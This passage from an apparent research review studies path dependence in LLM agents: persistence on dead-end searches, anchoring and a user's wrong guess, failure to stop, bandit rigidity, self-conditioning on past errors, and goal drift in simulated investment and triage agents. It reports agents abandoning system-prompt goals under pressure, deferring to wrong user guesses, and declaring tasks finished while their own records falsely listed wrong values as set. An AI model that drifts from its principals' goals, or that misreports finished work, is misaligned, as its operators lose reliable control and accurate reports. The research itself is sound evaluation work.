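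For Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the share of runs with a switch was 100% with no history (*p*₀), 87% after the neutral history (*p*_N) and 23.5% after the dead end (*p*_D). The total fall therefore splits into two parts:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

76.5 = 13 + 63.5

Having a long history of any kind accounts for 13 points, and the content of the dead-end history accounts for 63.5. The 13-point figure may understate the effect of length, because the switching rate started at its maximum.

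All the other models with usable results switched every time after the neutral history. The table shows how much less often they switched after the dead end. It also gives the results of a second comparison, in which the prompt described the same dead-end work as either the agent's own or another assistant's.

| Model | Fall in switching from the dead end, in points (95% interval) | Switching after another's work minus switching after own work |
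|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 (55.3 to 70.1) | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 (4.0 to 12.0) | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 (3.3 to 11.1) | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) | +2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) | −0.5 |

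Eight of the nine models switched less often because of the dead end, but for seven of those eight the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 points. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, has a safety filter that blocks fabricated tool histories, so it appears only in the authorship comparison, where the difference was 1.0 point.

#### Whether the dead-end effect is a sunk-cost effect

An agent that gives weight to effort already spent on the committee route would switch less often, but so would an agent that copies search terms from earlier in its context, since only the dead-end history contains the committee's names. The prompt also told the agent to "Continue your investigation from where you left off", and after ten steps on one route, an agent following instructions could take that to mean it should stay on that route. An agent that answered without searching again would also count as not switching.

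If accumulated effort kept an agent from switching, each extra step should make switching less likely. Xiao and Yu also tested histories of two and five dead-end steps. Qwen3-Next's switching had already dropped sharply after two steps, while the other models showed smaller decreases or none over the whole range. A large drop after two steps fits copying or obedience better than it fits a growing investment.

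The authorship comparison tests whether a model persists in order to justify its own decisions. If it did, it should switch more readily away from another assistant's dead end, which would make the last column positive. Xiao and Yu detected no difference in any model. The estimate for Qwen3-Next was negative, with an interval from −15.6 to −0.3, but it did not pass their significance test.

This result counts against self-justification, the explanation closest to Staw's experiment. It doesn't rule out sunk-cost reasoning in general, because people can also refuse to let someone else's spending go to waste. It also doesn't fully rule out a role for authorship. Both versions summarized the earlier work briefly in the user's message, and Khullar and colleagues found that describing work this way matters much less than placing it in the model's own turns. Three models also showed a difference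 of exactly zero, with the same narrow interval that Xiao and Yu report where both arms switched every time. Those models probably ignored the dead end under either description, so there was no sunk-cost effect for authorship to change.

Kumaran and colleagues found that attributing an earlier answer to another model removed the answer's influence, so authorship may matter more for a stated answer than for a record of searches. For the dead-end result, "persistence on a recorded route" is a safer name than "sunk cost" because it describes what the agents did without assuming why.

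Xiao and Yu also had agents do the unproductive work themselves, with the first five searches rigged to favour the dead end. This avoids prefilled text, but many runs ended before the agent made an unrigged search. Qwen3-Next made one in only 25 of 200 runs and switched in 24 of those. Claude Opus 5 made one in 199 runs and switched in 85% of them. Qwen3-Next's early stopping in the other 175 runs might worry a developer more than its persistence with the dead end, but without a matched neutral condition, neither figure measures a history effect.

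### Result order and a user's guess

The same study tested two other ways the start of a search can affect its outcome. In the anchoring experiment, the first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the first two changed, and the agent had three tool calls. Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points in GLM-5 and by 66 points in MiniMax M2.5, with seven other models in between. GLM-5's figure is low partly because it declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials. Claude Fable 5's result was unreliable because many responses were missing.

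When the researchers put the full text of the evidence into the prompt, its order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next, where the effect was 7.5 points. That version also removed the cost of opening documents, so it does not isolate the effect of searching. Still, the ranking of two search results is a small event in Arthur's sense, and it has more influence when the agent must decide what to read next. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right one, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials where it did not open that document. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the trials where it had opened the right document.

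The confirmation experiment added a user's guess to the question, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" When the guess was wrong, six of the nine models with usable results lost between 15.2 and 43.5 points of accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

The six models went wrong at different stages. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol found opposing evidence less often, with Luna's rate falling by 55.5 points. Luna included the guessed name in 79% of its searches, up from 14%, and a keyword search for a name mostly returns documents that mention it. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing evidence but opened it less often. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly opened it but still made more mistakes.

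A wrong guess from the user may influence agents through sycophancy or ordinary trust, so its effect is weak evidence about self-anchoring. Xiao and Yu also tested self-anchoring more directly by asking agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's gain was detectable. The models could not know anything about invented people, so their hypotheses may have been too vague to stick to.

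The researchers then tested two instructions on six models to see whether they would counter the wrong guess. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis, and the other was to read at least one source for each candidate. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, seek opposing evidence | Opposing evidence opened, same instruction | Accuracy, read both sides |
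|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 |

Telling the agent to look for opposing evidence helped four models a great deal. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more of that evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used the evidence it read. MiniMax M2.5 read more of it but did worse. A developer who checked only whether an agent had opened evidence on both sides would have wrongly concluded that the instruction helped MiniMax but not GLM-5. Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory, and they did not test the instructions on dead-end histories.

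### Persisting with a half-full net

In a task from Holton and colleagues, a player fills fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish. Each round offers a different amount of each animal. A net holds only one kind, so a player who switches to another animal loses what is in it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into text and ran five models 40 times each, for 300 rounds per run.

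The contents of the net are a real advantage, not just a sunk cost. Suppose a net holds 33 units when full and already contains 20 of crab. If offers stay at 4 crab and 6 fish per round, filling the net with crab takes four more rounds and starting again with fish takes six, so the player should stay with crab. If fish rises to 11 per round and stays there, a new net takes only three rounds, so the player should switch, and staying with crab counts as persisting too long.

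The researchers used a model of the game's possible futures to calculate how much a player would gain by switching in each round. The indifference point is the gain at which the player is as likely to switch as to stay. It is zero for an ideal player and positive for one who persists too long.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
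| People | 3.17 | 38.63 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 38.95 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.67 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.08 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.07 | 82% |

GPT-5 persisted more than people did and filled fewer nets. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people, although Qwen3 32B made worse choices when it switched. The original data are public, so Gemini may have seen them in training. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, switched too often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up its first choice of animal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, which was too few switches to calculate an indifference point.

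This calculation accounts for the value of a half-full net, so it is a better measure than a count of switches. It detects excess persistence but doesn't identify the cause. A player may misjudge future offers, repeat its last choice out of habit, or be averse to losing what it has caught.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour elsewhere in the paper supports habit as the explanation. In a potion-making game, it chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people, although it made the chosen potion correctly in only 7% of rounds. That game had no partly filled net to protect. An experimenter could separate the causes by starting some nets half full, without any effort by the player. If a model stayed with those nets as often as with nets it had half filled itself, past effort would not be the reason.

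### Failing to stop without a sunk cost

An agent can also continue because nothing makes it stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied agents whose search tool had failed. Each question came with its own set of ten paragraphs, and the agent could take up to eight actions to search and answer. The failed tool returned paragraphs that belonged to other questions. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that asking could not affect the original run.

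The models whose judgements were recorded called the failed results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents tested then answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

A simple count would misread this behaviour. An agent that always answers at its sixth action has usually seen more useless results by then, so it appears to respond to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories at the same step:

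Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

The difference is zero for an agent whose stopping depends only on how long it has been running, and positive for one that stops because useless results have accumulated. For the four general-purpose open-weight models, it ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative value can mean that agents answer once they have found something useful, but a separate analysis that accounted for this showed no rise in stopping as useless results accumulated.

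Both histories contain the same number of searches, so the agent has put the same effort into each. Δ therefore measures whether the agent acts on evidence, and even a strongly negative value would not show that the agent was protecting an investment.

Other results make a sunk-cost explanation less likely. When Zhang and colleagues added a second, working search tool, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B typically switched to it after the first useless result. On questions with a failed source, Qwen3-32B answered from memory 11% of the time without reasoning first and 97% of the time with it. A sunk-cost effect would not obviously disappear when a model starts to reason. With reasoning, the model also answered too early on 47% of questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures, so reasoning did not make it base its decision on the evidence. These agents seem to lack a step that turns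 a series of correct judgements into a decision.

Giving the models more information rarely made them stop searching and answer. When the three smallest models knew they had eight actions, they usually answered on the eighth, and when they had sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth. They still waited for the deadline when each search deducted 0.05 points, against 1 point for a correct answer. Showing them a running count of useless results did not lead them to use it to decide when to stop. A written rule to answer after five useless results had a partial effect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

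The effective fix was to have the software apply the rule and remove every action except answering. This raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 points in the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over six patterns of tool failure and recovery. Without this help, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped in response to the evidence, and only partly. It still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have stopped it.

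The researchers wrote down their main predictions before the runs that tested them, but did not register them externally. They defined Δ after seeing earlier results, then repeated the test on 300 new questions, where all nineteen predictions held. The tool failures were artificial, and most were easy to spot. When the failed tool instead returned paragraphs on the right topic, agents judged them less accurately but still answered at most 23% of questions after five useless results.

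The same set-up could test for sunk cost directly. After five useless results, the prompt would give the price of each past search as either $1 or $100, chosen by coin toss, and the price of each further search as $1. The evidence and the remaining costs would be the same in both cases, so any difference in how often the agent stops would be due to the money already spent. The test needs questions on which the agent stops about half the time, so that it has room to stop less often.

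## Measuring repeated actions, errors and goals over long runs

An agent can repeat itself over a long run even when it has no stated answer to defend or investment to protect. The simplest test of this is a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Repetition alone is not a fault here, because a good player tries each option often enough to learn its value and then mostly picks the best one.

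### Repeated choices between uncertain rewards

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between Planet X and Planet Y for 100 rounds, with 200 runs per condition. Each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their rewards. In one condition, each planet gave a reward 25% of the time.

In the first round, the models almost always chose X, the planet listed first. They then favored whichever planet had given them early wins and almost stopped switching. Under the least random sampling setting, they switched after only 3% to 9% of the rounds without a reward. In 90% to 97% of runs, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time.

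Averages hide this pattern. In one setting, DeepSeek chose each planet 50% of the time overall, but the standard deviation across runs was 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. Most runs had settled almost entirely on one planet, about half of them on X and half on Y. People in an earlier experiment also chose the two planets about equally often on average, but their standard deviation was only 0.18. The models' runs are a small-scale version of Arthur's process, in which early chance events decide a lasting outcome. The lock-in did no harm here, because the planets were equally good.

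The models' initial preference for X also did little harm when X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. Under the least random setting, GPT-4.1 earned 73 rewards per run and Gemini 2.5 earned 74, while always choosing X would have earned about 75. But X was both the better planet and the one listed first, so the preference helped them. A version in which Y was better would show how many rewards the preference can lose them.

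#### Separating habit from reward learning

A model may stay with a planet out of habit or because it has learned to expect more from it. Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model in which each result *r* moves the chosen planet's estimated value V by A(r − V), and

P(choose Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(V_Y − V_X))).

The learning rate A was low, at 0.09 to 0.22 when the planets were equally good. The parameter τ, which sets how consistently a player picks the higher-valued option, was almost 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They concluded that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

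Their equation has no term for habit, however, so a habit could only show up as a high τ. If a payout counts as 1, the equation predicts that a model will choose a planet worth 0.25 over a planet worth 0 only 78% of the time, even when τ is 5. But the models stayed after more than 90% of failures. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a repetition term in future work.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, had already used one. In their equation, a player gives each option *k* the score

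Qₖ + φSₖ + ρ (if *k* was the last choice),

where Q is the expected reward and S is the uncertainty about it. The log-odds of choosing one option over another are β times the difference between their scores. A positive φ means that the player seeks out uncertain options, and a positive ρ means that the player repeats choices beyond what Q and S explain. Values calibrated to people's choices in a four-option game were about 0.17 for β and 5.4 for ρ. Having just chosen an option therefore multiplied the odds of choosing it again by exp(0.17 × 5.4), or about 2.5.

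By this measure, people repeated themselves more than most models did. When they answered directly in a two-option game of ten rounds, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 repeated their choices less than people did. When the prompt asked them to think aloud, Gemini came close to the human level and DeepSeek exceeded it, but GPT-4o mini still showed no tendency to repeat. In the four-option game, where the payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, the models showed no consistent pattern. As in the planet game, each model read a list of its own past choices.

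The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted how often models switched, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated the repetition left over after accounting for reward and uncertainty. The studies also used different models, payoffs and numbers of rounds. The leftover repetition does not prove habit, since three standard bandit algorithms also had a positive ρ, although they contain no rule for repeating a choice. These algorithms return to the leading option until new results change their estimates, and the fitted equation counts some of that as repetition.

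Showing players what the other option would have paid makes the two explanations easier to separate. Horowitz and Plonsky did this in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) and counterbalanced the order of the options. In one game, option A paid 6 half of the time, and option B paid 9 whenever A paid nothing. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, playing in an ordinary chat with their own history, always chose the option that had paid more in the previous round, even when that meant switching. People did so 58% of the time. Habit therefore had no detectable influence on the models in this game.

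In tasks with several players, repeated actions can also be mistaken for preferences. A model that keeps paying into a shared fund may have a preference for helping the other players, or it may just be repeating its last action. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimates a model's preferences together with its tendency to repeat actions, its short-sightedness and its random lapses. This method predicted new choices better than one that assumed the model planned optimally.

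### Frequent actions and failed calls

Another way to separate habit from learning is to give the model an invented history. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 ten buttons with different average payoffs. They invented a history of random button presses, then repeated the last press up to 100 times. The model's next choice could be the most frequent button in the history, the best-paying button so far, or some other button.

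The 2-billion-parameter version chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias. The 27-billion-parameter version chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time and mostly chose the button with the highest reward it had seen.

The larger model still narrowed its options early. Working from its own history, it tried only 6.5 of the ten buttons on average in 50 steps, even when it reasoned before choosing. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as a standard algorithm that they treated as optimal. It could use this evidence but didn't gather enough of it by itself.

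Reinforcement learning partly corrected the small model's frequency bias. After up to ten repetitions, the training cut the share of choices going to the frequent button from 70% to 35%, but the share remained high after many repetitions.

A single failed action can have a similar influence on small models. *Feedback That Backfires* measured how likely six models were to write a particular tool call before and after that call and its error message appeared in the context. The call was never a model's most probable output beforehand, so the history was in effect invented. Afterwards, the most probable output was an exact copy of the failed call on 19% of items. Most of the increase in the call's probability remained when a neutral reply replaced the error message, so it came mainly from the text of the call.

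### How past errors lead to new ones

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing H steps without error is pᴴ. When *p* is 0.99, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99). This calculation assumes the error rate stays constant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge.

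1. The prompt gives the model a table of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99.
2. In each turn, the user names one or more words. The model looks up their values, adds them to a running total and replies with the new total.
3. The researchers check whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so one old mistake does not make every later answer wrong.
4. To test the effect of past errors, they replace the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format and choose what share of them is wrong.
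5. They compare the model's accuracy at turn 100 across histories with different shares of errors.

Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But with one word per turn and its own earlier answers in the context, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open-weight models, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

The invented histories separate two causes of this decline. With no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which shows the effect of a longer context. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose. These histories had the same format and number of turns, so length cannot explain the additional loss, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

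They suggest it is related to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The user in this task never objects to a wrong total, so a long run of wrong totals may work like examples to imitate.

#### Tested remedies

| Change | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Up to more than 200 billion parameters | Nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered accuracy |
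| Built-in reasoning before each answer | Qwen3 reasoning models | Accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong |
| Prompt to reason step by step | Gemma 3 | Errors in the history still lowered accuracy |
| Prompt to recheck the earlier total | Gemma 3 and Qwen3 reasoning models | Early gain and then a sharper fall in Gemma 3, almost no gain in Qwen3 |
| Only recent turns kept in the context | Gemma 3 12B | Accuracy lasted for more turns |

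Built-in reasoning was the most effective remedy, but the reason is unclear. Reinforcement learning may have made the Qwen3 models less likely to continue a pattern. Or it may have helped that the software removed earlier reasoning from the context. The models did not refer to their earlier answers in their written reasoning.

Prompted reasoning was harder to test. The researchers had to keep the earlier reasoning because the models stopped reasoning without it. But if they changed only an earlier answer, it contradicted the reasoning above it. They therefore used a program to write flawed reasoning that matched the wrong answers, and accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

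Rechecking failed partly because the checks contained arithmetic mistakes and used up Gemma 3's limited context. Keeping only recent turns worked because the model needs just the last total to continue. An agent that still needs a requirement from its first message could not safely drop that message. Dropping old turns both removes old errors and shortens the context, so the result does not show how much each change helped.

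#### Evidence from agents and from models' own errors

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The figures were 33% on WebShop, a shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These agents were working from their own histories, so earlier errors could have led to later ones, but a hard task can also cause repeated errors that are unrelated to each other. The percentages therefore show how common the pattern is, not how often past errors caused it.

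Planted errors may also affect a model differently from errors it makes itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. This did not significantly improve performance, even on simple tasks, and the models were much worse at correcting their own mistakes than artificial ones. Even when a model noticed its own mistake, it often repeated it. An experiment with planted errors could therefore overestimate or underestimate self-conditioning in ordinary use.

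### A longer task with the model's own answers

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) examined a longer task without replacing the model's answers. Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records without using its built-in reasoning. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the code and the sum. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

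The model made no mistakes in the count in 16,000 steps. Its error rate on codes and sums stayed roughly level, although the data do not rule out a doubling. It got worse at recognizing duplicates. On one machine, its error rate on duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, mainly because it missed duplicates of items from much earlier and reported false ones.

Serval then counted only steps at which the model had made no earlier error of any kind. On the same machine, the rate of duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Performance can therefore decline over a long run without any past errors to imitate, although eight errors are too few to estimate the size of the decline.

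In another experiment, at about step 100, Serval set one count in the model's history 10 above the true value. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. This differs from self-conditioning as Sinha and colleagues measured it, because the model kept adding one correctly to a wrong number, and their scoring would have marked those later steps as right. When Serval stated the correct count before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

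Irrelevant text also caused errors. When Serval added a block of it before every message, the model lost count in every run. So when errors accumulate in a long run, the earlier errors may not have caused the later ones. However, Serval ran the changed-count and irrelevant-text experiments only on Qwen3-8B. In the undisturbed task, Qwen3-14B also kept a perfect count, but Qwen3-4B made counting errors in 14 of 20 runs and Qwen3-32B in 2. Adding one is easier than looking up a value and adding it to a total, so Qwen3-8B's error-free count doesn't contradict the result of Sinha and colleagues.

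### When the error is still in the environment

In both of these tasks, a mistake exists only in the text. An agent's mistakes also change files and databases, and the record of a mistake may help the agent repair the damage. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points after they had entered a wrong value in a planning task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from histories that other models had written, and the researchers measured how many of the next few entries ended up correct.

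The new agents got 50% of those entries right with the original record. When the researchers edited the record to show that the correct value had been entered, accuracy fell to 44%, because the environment still held the wrong value. When they left the error in the record and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value, accuracy was 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length.

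If the new agents had only been imitating past errors, the cleaned record should have helped them. The edits also differed in other ways, such as whether the correct value appeared in a user's note or in an agent's action. But the fall to 44% shows that hiding an error can do harm while its effects remain. Mismatches between the record and the environment also arise without an experimenter's edits. Agents declared the task finished in 1,074 of the original runs. In 393 of those, the environment held a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully set.

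### Goal drift

An agent may carry out each step competently and still stop pursuing the goal it was given. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm, where an agent bought and sold shares each quarter. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, set a goal such as minimising the portfolio's carbon emissions. The agent then received emails and news reports pressuring it to seek profit instead. In another version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to its main goal and then return to cutting emissions.

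The researchers compared each test run with a baseline run in which the agent had the same goal but no pressure or earlier phase. They used two measures, and set negative values to zero:

Drift through action = φ_baseline − φ_test

Drift through inaction = ψ_test − ψ_baseline

Here φ is the fraction of the available budget the agent invested in stocks that fit its main goal, and ψ is the fraction of its final portfolio still in stocks that fit the temporary goal. If the baseline agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies and the tested agent put in 60%, drift through action is 0.2. If high-emission companies make up 5% of the baseline agent's final portfolio and 45% of the tested agent's, drift through inaction is 0.4.

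The four models tested are now long out of date. When they worked from their own histories, they generally drifted more after a longer temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs and only a little through inaction. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action, because the agents often bought the right shares but failed to sell the old ones.

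To test whether the agents were repeating a pattern, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' responses from the temporary phase with random strings. Drift rose as this history grew longer. However, an agent that copied the random strings would make no trades and so receive the maximum drift score. The test therefore shows that agents can imitate their context, but not that they had adopted the temporary goal.

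#### Drift inherited from another model

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a measure that can return to zero when an agent recovers:

Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

An agent has a drift of 0.3 if 70% of its budget is in shares that fit its goal and 30% is in shares that don't. The agents' goal was now profit, and they were under pressure to cut emissions. All the newer models had almost no drift over 30 steps when they worked from their own histories.

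The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after a 30-step run in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally moved further from the goal. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps, then continued for ten more in which it should have returned to the main goal, before the tested model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps of taking over. Most of the other models again drifted through inaction, putting new money into the right shares but keeping the old shares.

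The new model received GPT-4o mini's portfolio as well as its messages, so part of the measured drift was already there when it took over. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the messages by giving a model the same portfolio with an empty context and seeing whether it sells the old shares. The portfolio alone would not explain why Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash added to the drift in the simpler version.

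Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories by changing the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Gemini 2.5 Flash continued another model's drift but not its own earlier goal, so resistance in one test doesn't guarantee resistance in the other.

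Unclear instructions caused some of the drift. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the system prompt specified that the budget included shares the firm already owned. A separate test of whether models follow the system prompt over a conflicting user message did not predict which ones would drift. Qwen3-235B did better on that test than every model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, but was among the most prone to drift.

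Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but faced pressure to prioritize by medical need. Drift was measured as the share of all patient pairs that were in the wrong order. When models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task made recovery easier. The agent can also reorder the whole queue at any step, whereas correcting a portfolio requires selling shares. Any remaining drift is harder to interpret here because a model might put the sickest patients first on ethical grounds, regardless of its history.

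## Testing whether equal starting points lead to different end states

Running one agent ten times on the same task will often produce several different results. Chance may have affected every step separately, or an early chance difference may have reinforced itself until it decided the outcome. The list of end states can look the same in both cases.

### Coin tosses and the Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a simple model of a self-reinforcing random process. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

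Suppose a thousand people each make 100 draws from their own urn. The average share of red draws is about one half, as it would be for heads with a fair coin. But every number of red draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the standard deviation of the red share across people is

√((100 + 2)/(12 × 100)) ≈ 0.29.

The share of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. This falls to 0.005 after 10,000 tosses, while the urn's standard deviation stays at about 0.29. In the two-planet game, where models settled on one of two equally good options, the standard deviation was as high as 0.45.

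Early draws also affect the urn's final share much more than early tosses affect a coin's. The first ten of 100 coin tosses account for 10% of the variance in the final share of heads. In the urn, the first draw alone accounts for a third of the variance in the share at which the urn settles, and the first ten account for 83%.

Heckman's lasting differences between people can produce exactly the same wide spread as reinforcement, so the spread alone doesn't prove reinforcement. Suppose each person tosses a bent coin whose chance of heads is a random number between 0 and 1. Every sequence of heads and tails is then as likely as the matching sequence of red and blue draws from the urn. An experimenter can distinguish the two only by intervening. Adding five blue balls to the urn makes red less likely from then on, but placing the coin tails up five times doesn't change its chance of heads.

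Runs of the same prompt start with the same model and text, and so with the same biases, but a run can acquire a lasting difference early on. For example, an agent might write "use Alder" in a settings file at its first step and follow that file from then on. The agent is path dependent because its end state depends on that step, but nothing has reinforced the choice, and editing one line would undo it at any time. In an urn-like run, each step that uses Alder makes the next one more likely to use it too, so a correction is harder the later it comes.

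### Branching from a saved state

An evaluator can test for both kinds of dependence by restarting an agent from either side of an early choice.

1. Run the agent until it is about to make the choice, then save its files, databases, context and settings.
2. Restore two copies. Have one continue with Alder and the other with Birch, using the methods of assigning a first choice described earlier.
3. Run many continuations from each copy with fresh randomness, and score each end state by a measure chosen in advance.
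4. Compare the variation between the two branches with the variation within them.
5. Repeat the continuations, but give both branches the same new evidence at the same point, and see whether their end states come closer together.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses saving and restoring in a physics simulator. Two branches restored from the same saved state have bit-for-bit identical histories, so any difference in their outcomes can be attributed to the experimenter's change. This is harder for an agent that uses the live web, because restoring the agent does not restore the websites it visited.

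*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) forks software-engineering agents at selected decision points and compares the original run's final score with that of an alternative continuation. The paper proves that, in a repeatable test environment, the expected difference equals the value of the action taken minus the average value of the alternatives sampled. The difference therefore depends on which alternatives are sampled. For an agent that picked Alder, it could be large if the alternative is an abandoned library and zero if the alternative is Birch.

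#### Variation between and within branches

Suppose that 90% of the continuations from the Alder branch finish with Alder, compared with 20% from the Birch branch. Score each end state as 1 for Alder and 0 for Birch, and give the branches equal weight. The average is 0.55, and the variance splits into two parts:

total = between branches + within branches

0.2475 = 0.1225 + 0.1250

The first choice therefore accounts for about half of the variance in the end state, and later events account for the rest. With few continuations, this calculation shows an effect even where none exists. If both branches had the same 50% chance of finishing with Alder, the calculated share of variance due to the first choice would still average about 5% with ten continuations from each branch, and about 0.5% with 100 from each.

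*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) similarly split the variance in results for game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, which were not language models. At each decision it sampled seven continuations and grouped them by their first action. For a strong agent, only 3.1% of the variance lay between these groups, compared with 40.5% for a weak one. But at 84.9% of decisions, all seven of the strong agent's continuations began with the same action, leaving no second group to compare. A low share can therefore mean either that the first action hardly matters or that the agent rarely varies it. To measure the effect of a rare first action, an evaluator has to make the agent take it.

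#### Whether the branches reconverge

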